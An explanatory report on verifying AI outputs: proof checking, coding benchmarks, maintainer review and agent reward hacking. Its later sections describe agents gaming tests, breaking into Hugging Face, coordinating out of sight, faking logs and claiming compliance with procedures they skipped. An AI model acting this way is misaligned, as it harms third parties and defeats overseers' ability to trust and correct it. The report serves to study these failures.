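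Marking the answer is still a standard way to train models on mathematics and code. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of training methods, describes it as low-cost and highly reliable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that step rewards are unnecessary when a program can check the result, but that marking outcomes alone may not be enough for subjective tasks such as creative writing.

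### Marking whole proofs

An answer key is no use when the problem is to prove something. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a later project at DeepSeek, found that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted proofs with obvious flaws. They therefore trained a model to mark proofs written in ordinary language:

1. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound one with small errors or gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0.
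2. A verifier learned to list each proof's faults and predict its score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the mathematicians'.
3. This left a loophole, because the verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right score and inventing the faults. The researchers trained a second checker to judge whether the faults were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result.
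4. A proof-writing model then learned from the verifier's marks. It had to assess its own proof as well as write it.

The second checker's average rating of the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

Without further training, the proof-writing model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Its reward was designed to change this:

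reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its self-assigned score × quality of its self-assessment

If the model writes a worthless proof and gives it full marks, it earns 0, but if it correctly identifies the faults and scores the proof 0, it earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore does best to find and fix its mistakes before it finishes, and to report any it can't fix.

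For the hardest problems, the model wrote many proofs and revised the best ones until one passed 64 separate attempts to find a fault, or for at most 16 rounds. Human experts then marked the results and found that the model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

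The experts' marks are important evidence because the final system used the same model to write and check proofs. A mistake the model consistently overlooks could pass all 64 checks, much as KataGo never learned about rings by playing itself. If a model writes its proofs in Lean, developers can use Lean's kernel to mark them instead, but people may find those proofs harder to read.

### Training a model to be clear

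People may also struggle to check ordinary written solutions. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* reports that when OpenAI researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems by marking only its answers, its solutions grew longer and solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

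The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. People became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on, especially on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

To keep the solutions clear, the researchers trained the models in a *prover-verifier game* with three roles:

- The **verifier** is a small model that scores how likely a solution is to be correct.
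- The **helpful prover** earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
- The **sneaky prover** earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

One large model plays both provers, with an instruction telling it which role to take. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of that model's computing power. Each round has three steps:

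1. The verifier trains on a balanced set of correct and incorrect solutions from the original model and from provers in earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains against this verifier in both roles.
3. Both models go back to their starting state for the next round. Only the collected solutions carry over, so each new verifier learns from a wider range of tricks.

The prover's reward depends on the role, the answer and how the verifier's score compares with the average for similar attempts. For a solution that scores 0.8 above average, the rewards are:

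| | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Incorrect answer | −0.8 | +0.8 |

Any solution with a score at or below the average gets −1, whatever the role or answer.

Nobody marks the steps in this game, so the baker's solution with two cancelling errors would count as correct because its answer is 42. The training would discourage that solution only if the verifier rated it unconvincing.

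Over several rounds, finding wrong solutions that fooled the verifier took more training, and the remaining mistakes became subtler. In one case, the only flaw was a phrase translated into the wrong equation. People also found these wrong solutions harder to judge, though that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. People became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often.

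The verifier's size relative to the prover seemed to matter. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training was unstable and the solutions were weak. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers could not rule out poor training settings as the cause.

The model trained to write clear solutions was less accurate, a loss the researchers call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put its accuracy at 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only to be correct. The clearer model could still be better for a pupil who wants to learn from the solution, but someone who can check the answer another way would just get more wrong answers from it.

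### Solving first and translating afterwards

The tax may arise because the same text has to help the model find the answer and help a reader check it. The OpenAI researchers suggested separating the two jobs, and Kim and Lee tested a version of this idea.

The researchers first trained a solver only to get correct answers. They then trained a translator to rewrite the solver's work so that a smaller verifier could check it, without changing the answer. A sneaky translator, which was given the correct answer so that it could avoid giving it, wrote convincing arguments for wrong answers. The ordinary translator lost reward if it made a wrong answer from the solver convincing.

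| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the tax almost disappeared. But the study used small, older models, and the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover couldn't reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee report that the translations generally became shorter and better organised, though they didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

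They call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. This is much weaker than requiring a faithful account of how the solver worked. If the solver reached 42 through errors that cancelled out, a translator could keep the answer and replace the errors with correct arithmetic. That would help someone check the answer but would hide the solver's mistakes from anyone assessing the solver's reliability.

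### Checking without seeing inside

People can sometimes verify a model's claim without knowing how the model reached it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* identifies when this is possible. The claim must be definitely true or false and must not change during the review. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the model answers, and the person must be able to carry it out fairly reliably.

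Suppose a model's answer is that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that two sessions with the same speaker must not overlap, and checks one at random against the records. If one of 20 requirements fails, each random check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the failure. The organiser would need 59 such checks to bring the chance of accepting the faulty schedule below 5%, so it would be better to check all 20 requirements.

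Random checks are much more useful when a single error affects many of them. To check a claimed product of two large tables of numbers (matrices), a person can multiply both sides of the equation by the same random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. This takes far less work than repeating the multiplication, and it catches a wrong product at least half the time. A wrong product has at most a 1 in 32 chance (about 3%) of passing five such checks, each with a new random list.

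Human mistakes weaken the guarantee. If q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c is the chance that the person performs it correctly, then a false claim can pass with a probability of up to

1 − c × (1 − q)

With q at 0.5 and c at 0.9, this is 0.55. Five passes no longer bring the risk below 5%, but six do. But the chance of performing all six checks correctly could be as low as 0.9⁶, or about 53%, so the person might often reject a correct product by mistake. Adding checks protects better against false claims but makes it more likely that true ones will be rejected.

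A proof written in ordinary language is more like the schedule than the matrix product, because one wrong line among hundreds can invalidate it. Finding no errors in a few random lines is therefore weak evidence that the proof is correct. A reader has to check the whole argument or have it translated into a form that a program can check.

### Written steps and actual reasoning

These checks show whether a claim or a solution is right, not how the model found it. Uesato and colleagues caution that most of a model's reasoning happens inside its network, and that the written steps may not represent it. Process supervision marks only the written steps, so a model can get a better mark by changing what it writes without changing how it reaches the answer.

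How a model found a mathematical proof often doesn't matter, since it doesn't affect whether the proof is sound. It matters more when people read a model's reasoning to find out whether the model is misbehaving. OpenAI's "Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs" recommends translating the reasoning into readable text, partly because training the reasoning itself to look good might encourage a model to hide its intentions.

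Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts then fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall did not mean that it took fewer. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

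## Software changes that pass the tests

Programmers often check software the way developers mark a model's mathematics, by comparing its output with a known answer. They write *tests*, short programs that run the software on chosen inputs and report any wrong result. Tests are easy to run and don't depend on anyone's opinion, so developers also use them to train and compare AI coding agents. Some agents break the rules to pass tests, but even an honest change that passes every test can be bad if it makes the code hard to read, repair or build on, since other people will have to work with that code for years.

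### What tests and maintainers check

Much of the evidence comes from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. A contributor proposes a change in a *pull request*. A *maintainer*, one of the people responsible for the project, then decides whether to merge it into the shared code.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark released in 2024, contains 500 problems for AI models, each based on a past change to a Python project. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. The model receives a description of a fault and the code as it was before a person fixed it, then writes its own fix. The fix has to pass two sets of tests, which the model can't see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. The other set, called regression tests, passes on the old code and should still pass after the fix,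 to show that the fix hasn't broken anything else those tests cover.

Maintainers look for more than passing tests. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures whether maintainers would merge a change. The coding company Cognition built it with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. A change should work, break nothing, follow the project's conventions, alter only what it needs to and include useful tests. The benchmark checks those tests by running them on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes with or without the repair provides no evidence that the repair worked.

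One FrontierCode task shows how a change can work perfectly and still be unacceptable. A program written in C++ printed warnings from many different places. The agent had to write a function called LOG_WARNING, which adds the word "warning" and sends the message to the standard error stream, and then use it for every warning in the program. For a warning of two lines, the maintainer wanted code like this:

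```
LOG_WARNING() << "This file is out of date.\n"
              << "Some checks did not run.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, consistently wrote code like this instead:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "This file is out of date.\n";
std::cerr     << "Some checks did not run.\n";
```

In C++, std::cerr is the standard error stream, so both versions print the same text in the same place and pass the same tests of the program's output. But if a programmer later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a log file, both lines go to the file in the first version, while half of the warning still goes to the screen in the second. The maintainer had made this a reason to refuse the change.

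A test could reveal the difference by changing LOG_WARNING and then checking where each line goes. But nobody can write a test for every change that future programmers might make, so maintainers read the code and use their experience to judge which designs are likely to cause trouble.

### How often maintainers refuse working code

The AI evaluation organisation METR published a study in March 2026 that measured how much test scores differ from maintainers' decisions. Four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and nobody told them which changes came from AI.

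The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, even though the projects had merged all of them. This shows how much reviewers' judgements vary. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

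Some changes were refused for poor code quality, such as being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. Others were refused because they broke something else or did not solve the problem, so the tests had missed real faults as well as matters of style. The reasons shifted as models improved. Claude 4 Opus had barely more changes accepted than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but far more of its failures were due only to code quality.

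METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions or one round of feedback might have fixed many of the quality problems. The review conditions were also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which lowered the standard for the AI changes.

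The study covers models from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer models have improved. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks, at 34.3%. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on a revised version of the benchmark. On version 2.0, which has larger tasks and stricter requirements, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%.

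Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a change earns a weighted score for meeting the maintainers' criteria, but gets zero if it fails any criterion they consider essential. The share of acceptable changes is therefore at least as high as the score. A zero can also mean that the code didn't work, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the gap that METR measured. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure these systems. Still, the scores suggest that the best models now often meet maintainers' standards on difficult work, but not reliably enough to skip review.

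### Tests that reject good solutions

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently across 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, and in most of the flawed ones the tests required something that the problem description didn't mention.

In one problem, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code ignored the types that programmers had declared for their variables. The original fix included a helper function called get_annotation, which the tests loaded by name, but the description given to the model never mentioned it. A model could therefore fix the diagrams completely and still fail every test in the file, because it had given its function a different name or had not needed one.

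Tests like this also check whether the solution resembles one person's method, although they appear to check only the outcome. About 35.5% of the problems in the audit had this fault. A further 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description didn't mention. In one of them, the original change fixed three bugs in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

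METR's maintainers found fewer mistakes of this kind. They reviewed a small set of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one of them. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and METR's sample came from only three of the twelve projects.

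Flawed tests also make a high score harder to interpret, because a model that has seen the answer can pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. The tests for one problem required a setting called edit_only, which the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the published release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory.

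OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit suggested that about 30% of the newer benchmark's 731 problems were also broken. Some of its tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Both benchmarks took their tests from real pull requests. Programmers wrote those tests to confirm that one particular change worked, and had no reason to allow for other solutions.

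To avoid this, FrontierCode uses an AI model to adjust the tests to each solution's function names and error messages. Each task's author also writes a valid alternative solution to check whether the marking scheme wrongly rejects it. These precautions take more than 40 hours per task, and the alternatives are still limited to what the author can imagine, so very unfamiliar solutions are the most likely to be missing.

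### What happens after the merge

A maintainer who approves code is predicting that it will be good to have. Researchers have followed agents' code after projects accepted it to see how it turned out, but their measures give conflicting results.

Approval doesn't show that a change works as described. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied changes that AI agents made to speed up software. They reran 30 merged changes and measured the effect. Eighteen delivered the claimed gain, three delivered less, and nine made no significant difference or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that no test covered. In a case outside those 30, an agent reported that its change made a calendar program 85 times faster. Maintainers merged it in just over an hour, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

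Across 1,262 such changes, acceptance depended more on the agent's past record in the project than on the kind of fix or the evidence offered for it. Relying on past record makes sense for a busy maintainer, but it means trusting the contributor more than checking the work. METR's maintainers may have read more carefully than maintainers usually do, since METR paid them for their time and offered a bonus for high-quality reviews.

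Researchers can also scan merged code for known kinds of fault. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran an automatic checker on Python projects before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one new problem. Most of the problems were "code smells", such as repeated text or needlessly complicated functions, which make code harder to maintain but don't stop it working. The checker found only 48 likely bugs, but rated 41 of them in its most serious category. Nearly half were calls that gave a function the wrong number of inputs, which can crash a Python program. The study did not include human-written fixes, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

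Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, did compare agents with people. This table shows how often projects undid a change within 90 days of merging it:

| Author | Changes undone |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people, and in opposite directions. The averages may reflect the tasks as much as the agents, because developers choose which agent gets which task. The changes also date from December 2024 to July 2025, before the current models were released. Still, the figures are a good reason not to treat "AI-written code" as all alike.

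Kraishan also counted later edits to the file that each change had altered most, and divided that count by the number of lines in the change. By this measure, Claude Code's changes needed less follow-up work than those of any other group, including people. But they were also by far the largest, with a median of 495 lines against 52 for people. A later edit counts ten times as much for a 50-line change as for a 500-line one, so some of Claude Code's advantage comes from dividing by the number of lines.

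Studies of how long agents' code survives unmodified have had conflicting results for similar reasons. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, note that one earlier study found that human code lasted longer, another found little difference, and Kraishan found that some agents' code changed less. To find out why, they analysed the same 854,139 lines of code in 88 ways.

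One choice in measuring how much of an agent's work survives is whether to count changes or lines. Suppose an agent makes nine changes of 50 lines each that nobody touches, and one of 10,000 lines that somebody rewrites within a week. Then 90% of its changes survive, but about 4% of its lines. Both figures are correct, but they would lead to opposite conclusions about the agent.

Another choice is whether to treat lines of code as independent. A single reorganisation of a project can rewrite thousands of lines at once, which provides much less evidence than thousands of separate changes would. When Rahman and colleagues treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects suggested that people modified Devin's code sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three did, no more than they found after shuffling the labels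 at random.

The results were more consistent for agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot. Their code tended to last longer than human code under most methods. Rahman and colleagues also found, with every counting method, that people made most of the later changes to agents' code. But even a reliable survival rate is hard to interpret, since code can stay unchanged because it works well or because nobody understands it well enough to risk changing it.

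### The Bun port: an existing program as the standard

Tests are much stronger evidence when they were written for a program that already works. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript, originally written mainly in a language called Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated all 535,496 lines of Zig into another language, Rust, in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, works for Bun's owner, Anthropic, and used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model.

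The translation to Rust was meant to prevent memory errors. In Zig, programmers have to release memory by hand. Mistakes in Bun's code usually caused small leaks, where the program kept memory it no longer needed. Occasionally Bun crashed because it used memory it had already released or released the same memory twice. Rust can release memory automatically, and its compiler, which turns code into a program a computer can run, rejects most code that could cause such crashes. Sumner estimates that the translation would have taken three engineers who knew Bun well about a year. The AI work cost about $165,000.

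Three things made the result unusually easy to check:

- The old program already defined what the new one should do, so nobody had to work out what users wanted from a short description.
- Bun's tests were written in TypeScript and ran the finished program from the outside. They could check the Rust version without depending on how anyone had written it. On one system they made almost 1.4 million separate checks.
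- The compiler enforced rules about memory throughout the ordinary Rust code, including parts that no test reached. About 4% of the code is in sections marked "unsafe", where it relaxes some of those rules.

Sumner had the code reviewed as well as tested. For each piece of code, one copy of Claude wrote the translation and at least two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the writer's reasoning, so a persuasive explanation could not sway them. At one stage, Claude got the code past the compiler by replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders, and it began adding long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

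The new version passed every test on all six systems that Bun supports, and Sumner reports that the team did not skip or delete any tests. But users and developers later found 19 faults that the old version did not have, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but works differently. For example, the "assert" command in Zig always runs the instruction inside it. The Rust command that replaced it runs the instruction only in the version programmers use for testing, so the version released to users skipped a necessary step.

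Another fault came from a temporary value that nobody had replaced. It lowered the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but presumably no test did. More than a million checks still covered only a small part of what users do with the program.

The translation has worked well in practice. It fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version and reduced the memory used by 2,000 repetitions of one task from 6.7 gigabytes to 0.6. Anthropic began using it in its coding tool, Claude Code, in June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) independently confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code.

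Even in this project, the form of the code mattered. Sumner had Claude follow the Zig version almost line by line. The result did not look like typical Rust, but programmers who knew the old code could understand it and compare the two versions side by side. A completely new design might have passed the same tests, but the team would have had to relearn the program before they could repair it.

A successful translation also needs people to keep it up to date. In November, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the data-transfer program curl, pointed out that curl had gained more than 200 bug fixes in a little over three weeks, and that none of several AI-assisted Rust rewrites of it had them. "Will these clones keep up?" he asked (quoted in Willison, 2026). Bun doesn't have this problem, because its own team adopted the Rust version and stopped developing the old one.

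### Finishing work without understanding it

Bun's developers knew their program before AI rewrote it, but people who use an agent for unfamiliar work lack that kind of knowledge. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied this with 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company.

Each participant had 30 minutes and an AI coding agent to build a program that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions made clear that the data did not record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. The researchers knew that an agent given the whole task at once would create this substitute from some of the data, then use the same data to predict it. For instance, it might label employees as likely to leave if they attended few meetings, then use meeting attendance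 to predict the label. The program would appear to be more than 90% accurate, but it would only be recovering a rule that the agent had made up.

Fifteen participants each produced a working prediction program, and 11 of these programs contained the mistake. None of those 11 participants noticed it. Only two participants in the whole study recognised the problem or deliberately avoided it, and both were experienced data scientists.

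Participants who left more decisions to the agent finished more of the task but understood less of what they had produced. The researchers asked each person afterwards how the program worked and split them into two groups by score. The higher-scoring group had completed 30% of the required work on average, and the lower-scoring group had completed 76%. One designer sent the agent only two messages and finished everything, but could not explain how the program worked and had not realised that the data were missing.

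Expertise helped, but only when people used it. Experts scored 51% on average for understanding, compared with 22% for novices. However, three of the eight experts left nearly everything to the agent, did not examine its work, and scored zero.

Participants who had been more willing to trust AI beforehand were more confident in their results afterwards, but their work was no more complete or valid. Their trust was not calibrated, because their confidence did not depend on whether the program was sound. Novices also tended to overestimate how closely they would supervise the agent.

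Some obvious ways of checking the work did not help. Two people who finished the whole task had agents review their own output, but neither person found the mistake. Two others read the agent's responses closely without knowing what to look for, and their programs scored only 38% for validity. In a separate exercise without AI, most participants who reviewed a flawed analysis caught errors that were visible in the text, but almost nobody caught those that required comparing a claim with the numbers behind it.

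The study was small, and its design can't show that delegation caused the loss of understanding. People who already understood the subject may have chosen to do more of the work themselves. The time limit also forced participants to choose between finishing and understanding, since the company had originally given job applicants several days for the task. With more time, some participants might have finished and then studied the result. The evidence that delegation led to less valid work is even weaker, because the programs of people with high and low understanding did not differ significantly in validity.

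Several participants described why a lack of understanding would matter later. One software engineer said that when the agent wrote a lot of code at once, it became hard to follow, let alone fix. An experienced data scientist found it hard to come back to work that AI had built from the beginning, and felt that starting with the agent's ideas had made it harder to think of other ideas. These problems arise after the tests have passed, when someone has to change the code, and people still make those changes for most agent-written code.

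## AI agents that reached results by forbidden means

AI agents can also pass a test by doing something their instructions forbid. Developers call this *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Often it is a small trick inside one program. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for a way to pass their test.

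### The attack on Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents can attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions forbid any other method. But according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the intended weakness, which left many agents with no permitted way to get the flag.

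OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which gave them a way to get the right answers. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, which led them to expect a second check on whether they had used the intended weakness. They spent the next few days trying to get around that check.

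METR infers that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online, but also says that many carried on because of what they believed about the scoring. METR's explanation better fits the fact that the agents already had the flags.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include the second check and scored only the flag. An agent could have submitted its flag on the first day and received full marks, so the break-in gained the agents nothing.

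The number of agents involved is more certain than their motive. METR inferred the motive from about 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote, and an agent's written reasoning does not always reflect its actual reasons. The records were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, to analyze them. They found mistakes in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. OpenAI also chose which dates the investigators could examine.

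Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. One hesitated, then continued after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A few refused to join.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It blames reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication and agents' readiness to adopt each other's goals. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had also left out safeguards that it uses in its products. In a later evaluation, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software made agents less likely to compromise computer systems, in some cases 100 or more times less likely.

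On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate containment or oversight. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants court orders, penalties of $2,500 per violation and any profits from the alleged practices.

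According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, which supports OpenAI's claim that the problem is shared. But OpenAI's reply does not address the charge that it ignored warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that the company's own technical report describes several signs it missed or failed to act on.

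### Three problems behind a good score

An AI agent can score well even if its result only looks right, it used unauthorised means to get a right result, or it harmed other people. A better outcome measure would detect some of these problems but not all.

Suppose a test wrongly expects a program to add 2 and 2 and get 5. An agent can pass by writing a program that adds correctly except when both numbers are 2. The result looks right but is wrong, and better tests would expose it. Testers could correct the test's expected answer, or hide some tests so that agents can't tailor their code to them.

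Better tests of the result can't expose unauthorised means when the result is right. A flag is the same string of characters whether an agent retrieved it through the intended weakness or worked it out from the benchmark's code. OpenAI found another example in training, where an agent had to recreate a software package. The agent broke through the testing interface, copied the original package into its submission and earned a high reward. The copy would pass any fair test of what the package does, so OpenAI needed a record of the agent's actions to discover the copying.

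Evaluators can in principle measure harm to third parties, because it is an outcome. Hugging Face said the attackers accessed five customer datasets. But the ExploitGym score measured only whether agents obtained the flag, and the damage was on computers that OpenAI did not run. Hugging Face cut off the last agents on July 13, but OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own tests until July 20. Evaluators who have a record of an agent's actions can discover this kind of harm sooner, or prevent it if they are watching as the agent works. OpenAI had not turned on its monitoring of agents' written reasoning for these tests. It estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

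Agents must also be unable to alter the record of what they did. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had made the log show a false result for a command. The cases it found were all small, obvious experiments, but the agents were developing the technique to make cheating look legitimate.

### Promising to follow a procedure

Sometimes the authorised method is part of the task. An auditor may have to open every file individually, and a hospital may require staff to remove patients' names before anyone analyses their records. If an AI system analyses the records first and removes the names afterwards, the report may be identical, but the system has processed the private data it was supposed to protect.

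Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested whether AI models follow such procedures. Published in May, the study covers 13 experiments and 2,031 sessions, mostly with six models from 2024 and 2025. Shin compared what the models wrote with logs of the tools they used, and defined the gap as

compliance gap = rate of agreeing to the procedure − rate of following it

In the first experiment, models had to read 50 files one at a time, although they also had a tool that could process many at once. When the request was simply to check the files, none of the six models followed the procedure in any of the 60 sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions but never followed it.

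Other procedures had very different results:

| Procedure | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Read each file separately | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysis | 4% |
| Read three sources separately, then compare them | 20% |
| Report on each file before opening the next | 63% |
| Record a reason for every decision | 97% |

Shin attributes this pattern to training that rewards models for detailed, helpful text, including reasons, but not for doing steps in the right order. The pattern is consistent with that explanation, but Shin did not test it by training models with different rewards.

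Shin also argues mathematically that the gap is inevitable when training rewards only text. If two ways of working produce equally good text, they earn the same reward, even if only one follows the procedure. Such training therefore gives a model no reason to prefer the compliant method, but the model can still choose it, and the experiments suggest that it often does. When the request mentioned a deadline, average compliance in the file-reading task rose from 0% to about 75%. Removing the tool for processing many files had a similar effect, and in another experiment a single correction fixed the problem in all 30 sessions. The 0% result therefore describes the default behavior of older models, which were capable of complying.

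People could not detect the gap from the text. Nine non-experts judged 29 pairs of sessions without seeing the logs. In 15 cases the model had followed the procedure, and the majority recognised none of them. They agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, scoring 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Six AI models did somewhat better on the same material, averaging 40% to 53% correct, compared with about 33% for random guessing. Automatic scoring of the logs was at least 95% accurate.

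If an honest session and a dishonest one produce identical text, no reader can tell them apart. The AI judges' results suggest that the real texts contained a few clues. Still, an organisation that needs to know whether an agent followed a procedure should check the log rather than rely on the agent's assurance.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In the Hugging Face incident, agents joined in after seeing what others were doing. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test how much such exposure matters.

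The agents had to solve programming problems in which one visible test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, but allowed the agents to write "ABORT" and explain the problem instead. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything in the record to copy. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 without it.

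Once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. With only honest work in the record, 4% did. In another experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats and found the same effect in three OpenAI models:

| Model | No cheats in view | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
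| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 behaved very differently. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Agents likely copied the cheat for two reasons. The label "accepted" may have worked as permission, and the cheat itself showed them code that would pass. Vaid separated these by changing only the label. Agents copied the same cheat less when the record marked it as rejected, but most still copied it, so both the permission and the example matter.

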